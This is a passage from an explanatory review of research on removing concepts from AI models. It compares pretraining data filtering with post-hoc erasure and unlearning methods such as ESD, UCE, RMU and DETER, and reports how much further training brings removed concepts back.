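Items the filter missed could also help a concept return. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. The benefit of filtering dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish text stayed in the data. The filters meant to remove pictures of children also missed some, so the image models started with part of the concept in place. Missed items can't be the whole explanation, because Sprigatito came back in a model that started with none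 of that concept.

No study has filtered both a visual concept and a body of facts from the training data of comparable models and measured both in the same way. The protein study comes closest to a case between the two. The removed material was neither text nor images, and the ability returned almost completely.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large image generator on cleaner data is expensive, so developers often try to erase a concept from the finished model instead, adjusting its parameters until it no longer generates the concept on request. But the erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it.

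Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. In one experiment they erased 100 celebrities, trained the model further on pictures of other celebrities, and used face recognition software to check whether the erased ones had returned. With ESD, the share of pictures that correctly showed an erased celebrity rose from 14% to 95%. With MACE it rose from 4% to 39%, and with UCE only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

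UCE was stable, but it wasn't effective at every task. When the team used it to erase violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, 65% of the test prompts still produced unsafe pictures before further training, and 67% did afterwards. An erasure method can look durable partly because it removed little to begin with.

Some erased objects appeared even when nobody had asked for them. For example, one model that had lost the ability to draw cars drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. The researchers also proved, for a simplified mathematical version of such a model, that the erased concept inevitably returns to some degree whenever further training pushes the parameters in directions that overlap with those the erasure had changed.

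Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for a concept's return. They found that some components hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning and tend to drift back towards their original behaviour if an erasure method has altered them. Their method changes only the other components. In one test, the researchers erased guns from models and then taught them to draw a particular dog. The rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24% with ESD, from 0% to 6% with the new method, and from 0% to 34% with the new method when it was allowed to change any component. Li and colleagues say that neither their method nor competing ones can guarantee that a concept stays erased if a user deliberately retrains the model on it.

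Filtering out a concept before training should at least prevent this accidental return, because the model has no hidden knowledge of the concept for unrelated training to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this for text. Creţu and colleagues didn't run the same test on their image models, and Suriyakumar and colleagues studied only erasure, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches on images.

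For text, several teams have compared filtering with RMU, a common erasure method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of further training to undo RMU, about a seventh as many as they needed to undo filtering. Rathi and Radford found that undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing one that removed individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many. The size of filtering's advantage therefore depends heavily on the filter and the test.

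Developers can also combine filtering with unlearning. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data, restoring the removed concept took about 50% more training. They got a much larger gain with DETER, which trains the model at intervals during pretraining to become worse at predicting the removed documents. For their largest model, DETER raised the training needed from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, with little change in general performance. However, 2.1 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of what the model had trained on.

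Shilov and colleagues instead steered what the model learns from unwanted text into a small group of parameters, which they deleted at the end of training. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, no more than with their strictest filter. The method works better than filtering on items the filter missed, because the model tends to store what it learns from them in the same group of parameters. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

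RMU, DETER and the approach of Shilov and colleagues all require the developer to keep the unwanted material and train on it. That is feasible for medical text, but a developer can't lawfully keep CSAM for this purpose. The developer could apply these methods to legal material, such as adult sexual content, or use an image-erasure method that needs only a description of the concept.
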